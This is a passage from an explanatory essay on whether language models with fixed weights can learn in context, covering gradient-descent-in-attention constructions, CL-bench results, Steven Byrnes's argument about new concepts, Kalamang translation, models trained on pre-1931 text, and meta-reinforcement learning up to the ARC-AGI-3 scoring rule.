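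This is a two-layer network trained on artificial data, and its thresholds can't be used to estimate how many tasks a language model needs, since ordinary text doesn't divide into countable tasks. The more important finding is that the network needed varied training to infer a new rule from context, and could lose that ability with too much training on a limited set of tasks. If anything similar holds for large models, training the office agent for months on the same three accounting packages could make it quicker at recognising those packages but worse at picking up the rules of a fourth.

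### Gradient descent without changing the weights

Counting works for sequences of symbols. For rules that relate numbers, von Oswald and his co-workers give a more surprising explanation, that a network with fixed weights does a small amount of training on the examples in its context window.

The small weight changes of ordinary training usually come from gradient descent, which shifts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Take the simplest possible model, $y=wx$, with a single adjustable number $w$. Given $N$ examples $(x_i,y_i)$ and a step size $\eta$, the loss (the averaged squared error, with a conventional factor of one half) and the resulting change in $w$ are:

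$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(wx_i-y_i)^2,\qquad \Delta w=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(wx_i-y_i)\,x_i$$

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the task is to find the output for 3. The rule is to double the input, so the true answer is 6. The starting value is $w=0$, and the step size is 0.2.

- In the first step, the errors are −2 and −4. The change is $\Delta w=-0.1\,[(-2)(1)+(-4)(2)]=1$, so $w$ becomes 1 and the prediction at 3 is 3.
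- In the second step, the errors have shrunk to −1 and −2. The change is $\Delta w=-0.1\,[(-1)(1)+(-2)(2)]=0.5$, so $w$ becomes 1.5 and the prediction is 4.5.

Each further step halves the remaining error, giving 5.25, then 5.625, and so on towards 6.

An attention layer, the component of a transformer that lets one part of the input draw on the others, can arrive at the same numbers without ever writing down $w$. It compares the item it is working on (the query) with each earlier item, and adds up what those items hold, weighted by how well they match. Here the query is 3. Multiplying it by the two example inputs gives matches of 3 and 6, and the example outputs are 2 and 4:

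$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(x_i\,x_{\text{query}})=0.1\,(2\times 3+4\times 6)=3$$

This equals the prediction after one step of gradient descent from zero. The layer can also update the examples themselves, by subtracting the first step's prediction from each output. That leaves (1, 1) and (2, 2). A second layer does the same sum on these, gets 1.5, and adds it to 3 to reach 4.5. The two layers have done two steps of training without changing the transformer's weights. The $w$ that changed exists only implicitly, in the calculation for this prompt.

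This construction comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. It shows only that a layer could work this way, so they also trained one to see what it learned. Each training task had a newly drawn rule and, in most experiments, ten examples with ten numbers in each input. On 10,000 test tasks, the trained layer's predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient-descent step. Because different calculations might give similar outputs, the researchers also averaged the trained weights with the hand-built ones, after correcting for scale. The averaged layer did as well as either original, which would be unlikely if the two worked differently. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) later proved that, for a single layer of this kind on linear regression data, no setting of the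 weights does better than one such step.

Training also sets the step size, which limits how well the layer can adapt to new tasks. In the example above, a step size of 0.4 would have given 6 in a single step. Training finds the size that works best on average over the training tasks, but that size can produce large errors on other tasks. With examples (10, 20) and (20, 40) and a query of 30, a step size of 0.2 gives a prediction of 3,000 instead of 60. Von Oswald and colleagues found that the trained layer's errors outside its usual range grew just as those of gradient descent did.

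### How far the account reaches

Real transformers differ from this layer in several ways, and they resemble gradient descent less closely as the differences add up. The layer is *linear*, meaning that it omits softmax, the operation that turns the matching scores into proportions adding up to one. When von Oswald and colleagues put softmax and another standard component back, the networks still learned well and still resembled gradient descent, but less closely.

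Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with the same number of steps. Their behaviour closely matched a variant of gradient descent that also rescales the inputs between steps, so that learning is not slower in some directions than in others. The simple model can fit only straight lines, but an ordinary network layer before the attention layer can help it handle curved relationships by turning the inputs into more useful features. The straight-line learning then works on those features. Von Oswald and colleagues demonstrated this with sine waves.

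The construction also assumes that each input is already combined with its output, whereas text presents them one after the other. In a two-layer network that received them separately, the first layer learned to copy each output next to its input, and the second layer then did the learning. The two layers together therefore matched only one step of gradient descent.

These results concern small networks and simple regression, and von Oswald and colleagues expect them to explain only a limited part of what happens in large models. In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result, treating context as in effect setting a model's parameters for the case at hand. They show that adjusting parameters explicitly and adapting implicitly through context are mathematically equivalent, but only for squared error, linear outputs and fixed features. Language models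 are trained on a different measure of error, so the proof does not directly apply to them.

The account establishes that a network with fixed weights can run a learning procedure on the contents of its context window, and that training can produce such a network without anyone designing it. Nobody has shown that an office agent does anything like this when it reads a manual. The account also doesn't settle the separate dispute over whether such a procedure can supply a concept that the network lacks.

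### Invented laws and unfamiliar manuals

A manual is much harder to learn from than pairs of numbers. The best-known test of whether models can do it is CL-bench, which Dou, Zhang and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent and Fudan University published in February 2026. In CL-bench, a model has to take new knowledge from a long text and then reason with it. The researchers call this context learning and distinguish it from the older kind of in-context learning, in which a few examples mostly convey the format of a simple task.

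The benchmark has 500 such texts with 1,899 tasks. To keep the answers out of the models' training data, specialists invented material, altered existing material, or used obscure or very recent sources. One text sets out the legal system of a fictional country, with its principles and precedents, and the model has to decide cases under it. Others contain the rules of a new game, an invented programming language, or the manual for an unfamiliar product. The specialists spent about 20 hours preparing each text and its tasks. About half of the tasks come in sequences, where later tasks depend on the solutions to earlier ones. A model that attempted the tasks without the texts solved fewer than 1% of them, so what a model remembers from training is of little use.

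The tasks have an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria each, and a model must meet all of a task's criteria to solve it. Ten models, all in reasoning mode, solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks.

| Model | Tasks solved | Failures: context ignored | Failures: context misused | Failures: wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 55.3% | 61.5% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 56.0% | 66.0% | 40.3% |
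| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 59.3% | 65.4% | 33.9% |
| o3 | 17.8% | 59.7% | 65.1% | 33.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 17.6% | 58.8% | 65.8% | 36.0% |
| HY 2.0 | 17.2% | 60.3% | 65.6% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 3 Max | 14.1% | 65.1% | 64.3% | 39.6% |
| Doubao 1.6 | 13.4% | 66.3% | 63.0% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 66.1% | 60.0% | 38.4% |

The failure columns add up to more than 100% because one answer can fail in several ways. A model *ignores* the context when it leaves out something the text requires, and *misuses* it when it applies the text wrongly. Better models tend to ignore the context less often, though Gemini 3 Pro is an exception. They misuse it about as often as weaker models do.

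Gemini 3 Pro failed one task in which the context was the documentation for a fictional drone delivery service. A user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous material with a command that would override the safety checks. The documentation contained no such command, and Gemini correctly refused to use it. But the alternative it wrote left out the compulsory request for airspace clearance and did not specify which drone should fly where. Its answer met two of the four criteria.

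Scores depended heavily on how the new knowledge was organised. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that supplied regulations to look up and apply, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. Scores were much lower (by more than 25 percentage points for Qwen 3 Max) on legal advice, where the model had to weigh evidence and decide which principle governed a messy situation. The hardest of the four broad categories required models to discover a law in experimental data or work out how a simulated environment behaved, and the average score there was about 12%. Longer inputs also lowered scores. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

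GPT-5.1 graded all the answers, including its own. Two other models agreed with its verdicts more than 90% of the time, and human annotators who checked 100 graded answers also put its accuracy above 90%. That is decent for automatic grading, but with solving rates this low, an error of a few points is quite possible, so small differences in the table deserve little weight. Dou and colleagues give no human score for comparison, so it isn't clear how often a careful person would satisfy all 16 or so criteria on the first attempt.

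### Near misses

The all-or-nothing rule makes the results look much worse. A model with an independent 95% chance of meeting each criterion would solve only about 43% of tasks with 16.6 criteria. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) reran GPT-5.1 at a medium reasoning setting in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*. It met 76% of the individual criteria but solved only 22.55% of the tasks, and in 281 tasks it failed just one criterion.

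About three quarters of those single failures came from breaking a local rule about how to answer, not from missing facts. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a model that has to log anomalies in a stream of events. It detects that an event number is missing and reports this in its own words. The answer fails because the context, many pages earlier, had prescribed an exact warning label for that case. Nearly all such rules appear somewhere in the supplied text, though most are absent from the user's question.

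Helping the model find the relevant passages was not enough. Zhong and colleagues tried twelve existing methods for searching the context, reorganising it, or having the model check its own work, and none improved on the plain prompt by more than one point. In their own method, the model lists the text's requirements, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the list and repairs it. This raised GPT-5.1's score to 28.14% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.14% to 22.31%. Lists taken from other tasks pushed the score below that of the plain prompt, and an equal amount of general self-criticism brought no improvement, so the gain depended on listing the task's own requirements.

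People designed this procedure and gave the model sample lists from other tasks, so some of the gain comes from outside help aimed at this kind of test. The remaining failures are more telling than the gain. The lists covered 94.4% of the relevant criteria, yet Zhong and colleagues still saw GPT-5.1 fail more than 70% of the tasks, so finding a rule in a manual and following it throughout a job are evidently different abilities. The all-or-nothing standard is harsh but reasonable for the office agent, because an agent that makes forty correct entries in a ledger but never closes it has also narrowly failed.

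### Newer scores

All ten models in the table date from 2025, and scores on ARC-AGI-2 have risen steeply since then, so the 23.7% figure is weak evidence of what the strongest systems of late 2026 can do.

Newer figures are patchy. Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page tracks the benchmark's public leaderboard, while the *CL-bench* page of the aggregator LLM Stats listed only one model in June 2026, MiniMax M3, at 20.5%. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes a companion test from Tencent's team that replaces orderly documents with everyday messages, fragmentary notes and records of people's activities. Machine Heart's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?* reports that leading models solve only about 14–22% of the test's 405 tasks, and again fail mostly by misusing the context.

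Tencent also evaluates its own models on benchmarks it built. In *Hy3 preview*, Tencent writes that it built both benchmarks from its own business scenarios, and reports solid gains on context learning for its new model. This was a minor concern in the original evaluation, because the team finished the data after the release of Tencent's HY 2.0, which came only sixth. Later Tencent models came out after the data was finished, so their gains are weaker evidence than gains by other companies' models would be.

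### Several tasks in one context

So far each context has concerned one subject, but an office agent's context window may contain a morning's work in the popular accounting package, an email about holidays and the manual for the old program. Li and colleagues have analysed what happens when examples of several tasks share one context.

Their starting point is the same simplified attention layer as before, with the restriction that each item can draw only on earlier ones. Such a layer has no notion of where one task ends and the next begins, so it averages over everything it has seen. Suppose the context holds many examples of doubling and then equally many of multiplying by four. The layer settles on the average, multiplying by three. Asked for the output at 3, it gives 9, when the current rule calls for 12. In general, if task $s$ has the rule $w_s$ and there are very many examples both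 in training and in the prompt, the systematic error on task $t$ is:

$$\left\|\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}w_s-w_t\right\|^2$$

More examples per task reduce random error but not this term. It shrinks only if the earlier tasks resemble the current one and so act as extra examples.

If a question about doubling now comes at the end of the context, the layer again answers 9, although it would have answered 6 after the first batch of examples. Li and colleagues call this forgetting, but unlike in catastrophic forgetting, no information is lost. Every example of doubling is still in the context window but has a smaller share of the average.

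Their formal measure of forgetting records how far a prediction has moved, whether the new prediction is better or worse, so it can count an improvement as forgetting. The final question in the purely numerical version is also ambiguous. Only the order of the examples shows which task is which, so a person who had seen both rules would have to ask which one applied.

Larger networks can also fail to keep tasks apart. A 12-layer network showed the effect on similar numerical tasks. Its error on later tasks first grew with the number of examples per task, peaked at around three, and then fell. Li and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on ordinary text. They gave it examples of classifying a text's sentiment as positive or negative, followed by examples of sorting news by topic.

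With one example of each, the model's accuracy on news topics was 58.0%, compared with 73.6% without the sentiment example. With 19 of each, this loss disappeared. The loss was much larger when the model went back to sentiment. Accuracy fell from 93.4% to 47.2% with one example per task, which is no better than guessing between two answers, and from 92.2% to 53.6% with 19. Ambiguity is a much weaker explanation here, because the text itself shows which task it belongs to.

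A model with 1.5 billion weights is tiny by current standards, and larger ones may well keep two such tasks separate. The experiment still shows that a model can forget earlier skills during a session even when its weights are fixed. Li and colleagues cite Kang and colleagues (2025), who reduced forgetting by scheduling the tasks and rearranging the prompt, so the order of the material deserves some care.

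The simplest remedy is to start each job with a fresh context window, but this also removes whatever the office agent has worked out about closing the day.

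## Whether a model with fixed weights can take in new concepts

The office agent loses little by starting over, because closing the day involves a single rule that an agent with bookkeeping knowledge can find again. It would lose far more if the job depended on a body of ideas that takes people months to learn. Researchers disagree about whether a model with fixed weights could take in such a body of ideas at all, however long its context window.

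Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in a March 2026 online essay and in the discussion under it that a model with fixed weights cannot take in new concepts. He imagines a language model trained on text that excludes linear algebra and everything that depends on it. (Linear algebra is the mathematics of matrices, grids of numbers that can describe operations such as stretching and rotating.) The model then gets linear algebra textbooks in its context window and has to answer hard questions that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that it would fail, because a typical sentence in such a book connects one unfamiliar concept to another, and a reader who knows neither cannot understand it.

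### The argument in four premises

Put as numbered premises, his reasoning is roughly this:

1. Learning a field means building concepts on concepts. Nobody can understand eigenvectors, for instance, without first understanding how matrices multiply.
2. A language model produces each token in a forward pass, which is one run through the layers of the network. Each layer can use only the results of the layers below it, so a pass has a limited number of serial steps.
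3. A field like linear algebra needs more serial steps than one pass contains.
4. Writing notes doesn't get round this limit. The weights stay the same, so at every pass the model has to make sense of its notes from the bottom layer upwards, just as it does with the textbooks.

Byrnes concludes that long context windows and scratchpads cannot replace years of weight change.

Premise 2 needs a qualification, because a model doesn't reread the whole textbook for every token. It stores the intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuses them. But a result stored at layer 5 has had only five layers of processing, and only layer 6 and above can use it. Storing results therefore saves computation but doesn't add layers of processing. In von Oswald's small networks, each layer did one step of gradient descent. At that rate, a pass through a hundred layers could do about a hundred steps, while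 training a network normally takes many thousands. Byrnes accepts that a future model might reproduce what a sealed room of human geniuses would achieve in a minute, but he doubts that it could reproduce what they would achieve in a century, when they might develop whole new sciences.

A human student can't follow the textbook on the first day either. But weeks of study change her brain, and by November she understands sentences that meant nothing to her in September. Byrnes thinks the student's notes contribute little to this change. If she could send them back in time to herself in September, she would still need the weeks of study.

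### Replies and answers

The most direct reply is to dispute premise 4. The limit on serial steps applies to a single pass, but when a model writes a token, a result from the top layer goes back in at the bottom. Reasoning models depend on this. Suppose a puzzle defines ten numbers, each in terms of the one before, and a model can follow only four definitions per pass. It can work out the fourth number, write down "11", and start the next pass from 11.

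Byrnes answers that the model's notes are just more textbook material. Textbooks already explain that a matrix represents a transformation, and repeating this in the notes won't help if reading it in a textbook didn't. The number puzzle works because the model already has the concept of 11. A note about eigenvectors is useful only to a reader who already has the concepts it uses.

That moves the argument to premise 3. The same critic replied that reading a good explanation may take far fewer steps than discovering the idea. A model could write several explanations, try analogies that suit its own early layers, and go back to whichever helped. To take an example that neither side used, someone who has never heard of a matrix can follow an explanation of eigenvectors that uses arrows drawn on a rubber sheet. When the sheet is stretched, most of the arrows turn, but a few keep their direction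 and only change in length, and those few are eigenvectors.

Byrnes grants that some textbooks are better than others, but he denies that any text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that has never seen linear algebra. The rubber sheet makes that denial look too strong if "explain" means conveying the basic idea. But the picture alone wouldn't enable anyone to calculate the eigenvectors of a large matrix, or to notice when there are fewer of them than expected. Much of the dispute is about whether enough explanations of this kind, written in old concepts, would give a model a working command of the new ones.

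The critic conceded that current models are bad at writing such explanations, and that predicting text may never teach them to do it. He suggested that reinforcement learning could, by rewarding models whose notes help them later in a long task. This supports the attack on premise 3 by proposing how a model might acquire the skill. Byrnes answers that no training method, including reinforcement learning, can teach a fixed network to replace a long learning process. He thinks the only practical way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to run them and actually change the weights. For the same reason, he distrusts work on algorithm distillation, in which a model trains on records of another system's learning. He allows that an ideal learner with unlimited computing power could replace such a process, so his claim is limited to networks of a feasible size. Nobody in the discussion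 had a calculation that would settle the disagreement.

Another participant, who mostly agreed with Byrnes, considered a network whose first layer could directly read the last layer's output for the previous token. A sceptic would say that the weights still give the network no understanding of the new concepts. An optimist would say that the weights need only contain the procedure for learning, while the understanding builds up in the activations, the numbers that the network computes as it runs. The optimist's argument challenges the inference in premise 4 that a model whose weights don't change has to start afresh. Von Oswald's networks are a very small example of such learning, since their weights did not contain the rule "double the input". But an ordinary model can return its last layer's output to its first layer only as a written token. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries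 at most about 17 bits, far less than the thousands of numbers in the layer that produced it. The model can pass on more by writing many tokens.

Finally, one can grant all four premises and still dispute how much the conclusion matters. AI research already has well-developed concepts and plenty of easy improvements left, so a model might automate much of it while adding few new ideas. This is compatible with Byrnes's own view of programming. He compares a model to a person who has read two billion lines of code, which would take about a century of reading day and night. He says such a person could do eight-hour programming jobs by recombining what they know, without learning anything new. The old accounting program poses a similar task for the office agent, so Byrnes's argument gives no reason to expect the agent to fail there.

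As evidence, he points out that companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, that models have more trouble with large private codebases than with common tasks, and that mathematicians had not seen models invent useful new frameworks. These observations, which date from early 2026, fit his view, but they would also fit a model that can learn new concepts from context but does so inefficiently.

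### One grammar book

The best-known attempt to teach models a subject from a single book uses Kalamang, a language documented so recently that training data contains almost no trace of it. In 2023 Tanzer and colleagues introduced Machine Translation from One Book, a test in which a model receives a 500-page Kalamang grammar and must translate between Kalamang and English. They reported that models could learn to do this from the context alone.

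A grammar book contains both explanations and translated example sentences, and the original test did not separate their effects. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) divided the book into the examples and word pairs (about 18,000 words) and the explanations (about 81,000 words). They gave each part to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and had it translate 100 test sentences. They scored the translations by how much their letters and words overlapped with a reference translation, with 100 as a perfect match.

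| Material in the context window | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Kalamang | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the examples. Scores for translating into Kalamang were 3.6 points higher with the whole book than with the examples alone, but Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary. Scores rose with the share of the test's words that appeared somewhere in the prompt, and the explanations gave no significant advantage beyond the extra words they contained. Those extra words are probably also why scores were higher with the explanations alone than with nothing from the book.

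Fine-tuning a small translation model on the book's example sentences took an hour on one graphics processor. The model scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, and 28.6 into English, clearly worse than Gemini. On this task, changing the weights worked about as well as filling the context window for translation into Kalamang, but not into English.

Translating Kalamang doesn't require many new concepts. Gemini already knew about dogs, fish and grammatical objects, and mainly needed the Kalamang words for them, so its success doesn't contradict Byrnes. Its failure to benefit from the explanations is closer to what he would predict, but the form of the explanations seems to have mattered. When Aycock and colleagues replaced them with standardised entries on grammatical features, such as word order and cases, Gemini was up to 3% better at telling the original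 sentence from a scrambled version than with the examples alone. The gain is small, and the model was a cheap one from 2024. The grammar was also written for linguists, so a learner's textbook might have worked better. The researchers don't claim that models can't understand books in general.

### Material that training never contained

Kalamang combines novelty with the ordinary complexity of a human language. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) tested language models on very simple artificial languages, drawn at random, by having them predict the next symbol. Even when the language models wrote out their reasoning, they did worse than n-gram models, which only count what has followed the last few symbols. Since the tasks didn't require building concepts on top of one another, a shortage of serial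 steps is a poor explanation for the result. Novelty alone was apparently enough to make the task hard, at least for models of that time.

Different training can produce nearly the opposite result. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a network with about 300 million weights entirely on artificial sequences, each generated by a new random system and none containing human language. With its weights fixed, the network then read Wikipedia in six languages and predicted each byte, the unit in which computers store text. Predictions are scored in bits per byte, where eight is equivalent to random guessing and two to choosing among four equally likely options. After a million bytes, or about 200,000 English words, the network scored between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language.

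The network also picked up a rough sense of number. After 8,192 examples in its context window, it identified the larger of two three-digit numbers 97% of the time when one was twice the other, and 68% of the time when they differed by about a fifteenth. A person would need far fewer examples, but would already have an idea of quantity.

A network with fixed weights can evidently take in a lot about material absent from its training, provided the training was varied enough. This agrees with what Gibson and colleagues found in much smaller networks. The result is weaker evidence against Byrnes than it first appears, because Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich tested prediction, and a network can become good at predicting the next letter of an article about eigenvectors without being able to answer a question about them. The network's design also matters, because fifteen of its twenty layers carry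 a running state from one byte to the next, which lets it accumulate results in a way that premise 2 leaves out.

A model can also take in a concept and still fail to use it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, studied models that were given new meanings in the context window. Open-weight models had trouble using the new meanings in simple tasks, even when their internal activations encoded them. The best closed reasoning models were unreliable too. If Byrnes's account were the whole explanation, the models should have failed at reading the new meanings, but some of the reading succeeded and they failed at using what they had read. Similarly, in the near misses on CL-bench, models could often list a rule from the text but still did not follow it. Byrnes may therefore be right that current models handle new concepts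 badly, while part of the reason is a weakness that better training could repair.

### Models that have read only old books

Training a model only on old text is another way to withhold knowledge, because a model that has read nothing published after 1930 should know nothing about digital computers. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They used it and smaller models of the same kind to test whether a model can learn to program from examples. They also tested a counterpart to each, with the same design but trained on modern web text. They put a few Python programs in the context window, then set programming problems and allowed 100 attempts at each.

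The old-text models did far worse than their twins, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as evidence that the model understood inverse functions. It may have, but ciphers and subtraction were both familiar in 1930, so the model had to pick up a new notation more than a new concept.

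The writer Robin Sloan is harsher in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)* (2026), arguing that a smart person from the 1930s could learn Python without difficulty, and that talkie shows a language model trained on text from that time can't really do so. He adds that the tests cover only a little of what could be tried. The comparison also favours the person, who would presumably get a textbook, a computer to try things on, and some weeks to practise, while talkie had only a few example programs.

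Some later information leaked into talkie's training text. An earlier version had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one has learned some details of the United Nations. Such leaks would tend to help the model, so they don't explain its poor programming results, but they would make a future success harder to interpret.

A more serious problem is that these models are weak in general. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7 billion weights on text up to 1913 and compared it with others. On a standard set of easy science questions, their model scored 43%, talkie scored 56%, and Qwen3-4B, a modern model with less than a third of talkie's weights, scored 77%. If a model struggles with school science, its failure to learn a new field from context is weak evidence of what a strong model could do.

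Neither model in its current form could be used for the linear algebra experiment. Arthur Cayley was developing matrices in the nineteenth century, so the training text for both could have covered them. Luo and colleagues' model also has a context window of only 8,192 tokens, too short for a textbook. An earlier cutoff would leave even less text to train on, so the experiment would probably have to use modern text with the whole field filtered out.

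### The missing experiment

Byrnes wrote in March 2026 that nobody had run his experiment, which would withhold a developed field from a strong reasoning model, give it the textbooks and unlimited room for notes, and then ask it questions that go beyond the books. None of these studies runs that experiment. They also leave open whether reinforcement learning could make a model's notes on such a field more useful to it. Premise 3 is also unquantified, because neither Byrnes nor his critics can say how many serial steps it takes to understand an eigenvector, or how many of those steps a good explanation saves.

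A convincing version of this test would need a second copy of the model that learned from the same textbooks through fine-tuning or a newer method that writes the context window's contents into the weights. If that copy also failed, the cause might be too few books rather than fixed weights. The questions should also vary in how many new concepts build on one another. If Byrnes is right, scores would collapse beyond a certain depth no matter how many notes the model wrote. His critics would expect a model with enough practice at writing notes to handle deeper questions as it wrote more.

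## Learning by trial and error with fixed weights

A textbook or manual supplies ideas that somebody else has worked out. If nobody has written one for the old accounting program, the office agent has to find out how the program behaves by pressing buttons and watching what happens. Unlike someone reading a manual, it has to choose actions that will reveal something useful. Developers can train a network to explore this way, so that it improves from one attempt to the next while its weights stay the same.

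### Rewarding several attempts together

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a system's weights so that actions that earned a reward on a particular task become more likely. Meta-reinforcement learning uses the same procedure to train the ability to improve over repeated attempts at a task. The developer draws a task at random from a large collection, lets the network attempt it several times in a row (each attempt is called an episode), and adds up the total reward. The network keeps its memory between episodes of the same task, and the developer clears it before the next task.

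Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the following quantity as large as possible (practical versions usually count later rewards a little less):

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{k,t}\right],\qquad a_{k,t}\sim\pi_\theta(\,\cdot\mid o_{k,t},h_{k,t}),\qquad h_{k+1,1}=h_{k,T+1}$$

$M$ is a task drawn from the collection $p(M)$, and the network gets $K$ episodes of $T$ steps each. At step $t$ of episode $k$, it observes $o$, has the memory $h$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r$. The last equation means that each episode starts with the memory from the end of the previous one.

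Suppose each task is an accounting program with a slow menu command, worth 6 points per episode, and two unlabelled buttons. One button enters the whole batch at once and is worth 10 points. The other does nothing. The useful button is on the left in half of the programs and on the right in the rest. If the agent gets only one episode per program, pressing a button is worth 5 points on average, so training would produce an agent that always uses the menu.

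With two episodes, the menu gives 12 points. An agent that starts with a button gets 20 if it guesses right. If it guesses wrong, it gets nothing in the first episode, then switches and gets 10, so its average is 15. With five episodes, starting with a button averages 45 points and the menu gives 30. Exploration needs no separate reward, because the later episodes count towards the same total. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the need to explore quickly as implicit in any objective of this form.

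### RL²

One of the simplest designs comes from *RL²* (2016). Its network is recurrent, which means that it passes a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Besides the current observation, the network receives its own previous action, the reward that followed, and a signal that marks the end of an episode. In the button example, a trained network would go through these steps:

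1. The hidden state is blank, and the network presses the left button.
2. It receives the information that it pressed left and got nothing, and the hidden state changes accordingly.
3. The next episode begins with this changed hidden state, which makes the right button the more likely choice. The network presses it and gets 10 points.
4. After the last episode the developer clears the hidden state. During training, the weights also shift slightly at this point, depending on the total reward.

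When the network is in use, the weight change in the last step no longer happens, but the network still switches buttons. The name RL² (reinforcement learning squared) refers to two learning algorithms. A slow one shapes the weights over many tasks. Those weights then implement a fast one, which stores what it learns about the current task only in the network's activations.

On small problems, the learned algorithm did about as well as theoretically optimal ones, and it showed some promise on tasks with much richer input. The slow algorithm was the first bottleneck, and the researchers expected that very long tasks would also need a better network design.

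Another limit comes from the objective, which trains the network to explore in a way that suits the tasks in $p(M)$. In the invented programs, the right button always worked if the left one didn't. If neither works in a new program, the agent may keep pressing the right button indefinitely, because it never had a reason to learn to return to the menu.

### Imitating another system's progress

A network can also learn this kind of behaviour without receiving any reward itself. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), Laskin and colleagues first used an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm to learn many tasks separately, changing its weights as usual. For each task they kept the history of observations, actions and rewards, from the clumsy early episodes to the skilled late ones. They then trained a transformer to predict each action in a history from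 everything before it.

The order of the episodes is essential because the play in these histories keeps improving, so the best guess about the next action is one slightly better than the play so far. A transformer trained only on expert play would just learn to imitate experts at tasks it knows.

When the frozen transformer starts a new task, its context window is empty and it acts like a beginner. As the window fills with its own actions and their results, it continues the record as it would continue a history from its training, by choosing better actions. Laskin and colleagues found that it improved this way in several environments, including some with rare rewards and some where its only input was pixels. It also needed less experience to improve than the algorithm that had produced the histories.

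Byrnes is among those who distrust this line of work. A model could improve across episodes without having learned to learn. Suppose that in every training task, a reward is hidden somewhere in a dark room. The original algorithm may need thousands of episodes to learn the way there through small weight changes. The transformer can produce a similar record of improvement by searching until it finds the reward, then going straight back to the same place in later episodes. Given enough time, the original algorithm could have learned a quite different task, but the transformer's strategy only works for finding things in rooms.

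The transformer is faster than the original algorithm, so it isn't a faithful copy, but either a better learning algorithm or a shortcut could explain the speed. A more informative test would move the reward each time the model finds it. A model that learns from results would soon stop going back to the old place, but one that follows a "search, then return" recipe would keep going back. The disagreement is partly about words, because "search, then return" is also a learning algorithm, though a very narrow one.

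### AdA

The obvious remedy for narrowness is a much wider collection of tasks. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried this with AdA (Adaptive Agent), which it described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). AdA acts in simulated three-dimensional rooms. A computer generates the rooms, the goals, and the rules for what happens when objects touch, such as two objects turning into a third. The agent has to discover hidden rules by experiment. It gets several trials at each task and keeps its memory between them.

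AdA and human players attempted the same 30 hand-written tasks, none of which had been used in AdA's training. The median score rose with the number of trials for both. On most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply as the people did, especially over the first few trials. This was strong evidence at the time that training on enough tasks can produce a network that experiments usefully on new tasks while its weights stay fixed.

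AdA's results were weaker evidence of a general ability to adapt. AdA had practised on a vast supply of generated tasks from the same simulated world, while the human players had only their ordinary experience. More trials improved AdA's score on over 80% of tasks, and it may already have done some of the others as well as it could. The median score could also rise even if AdA kept scoring zero on several of the 30 tasks. All the tests took place in the kind of rooms AdA had trained in, so they give little idea of how it would perform elsewhere.

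### Games without instructions

Language models can learn by trial and error if the context window contains a record of what they have tried. The best-known test of this is ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the coloured puzzles. Each of its 135 games shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. After each action, the player sees what has changed. Nobody tells the player the rules or what counts as winning.

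Each game has several levels, and random play sometimes completes the first. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers left out numbers, letters and familiar pictures such as keys, and avoided similarities with existing video games. They also checked that a million random moves would not beat any level after the first.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test companies' models, and keeps the remaining 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics.

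The score depends on how many actions a player needs. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, however long it takes, but restarting a level does. For a level $l$ that people typically complete in $h_l$ actions and the model completes in $a_l$, the level score $S_l$ and the score $E$ for a game with $n$ levels, of which the model completes the first $k$, are roughly:

$$S_l=\left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2,\qquad E=\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}$$

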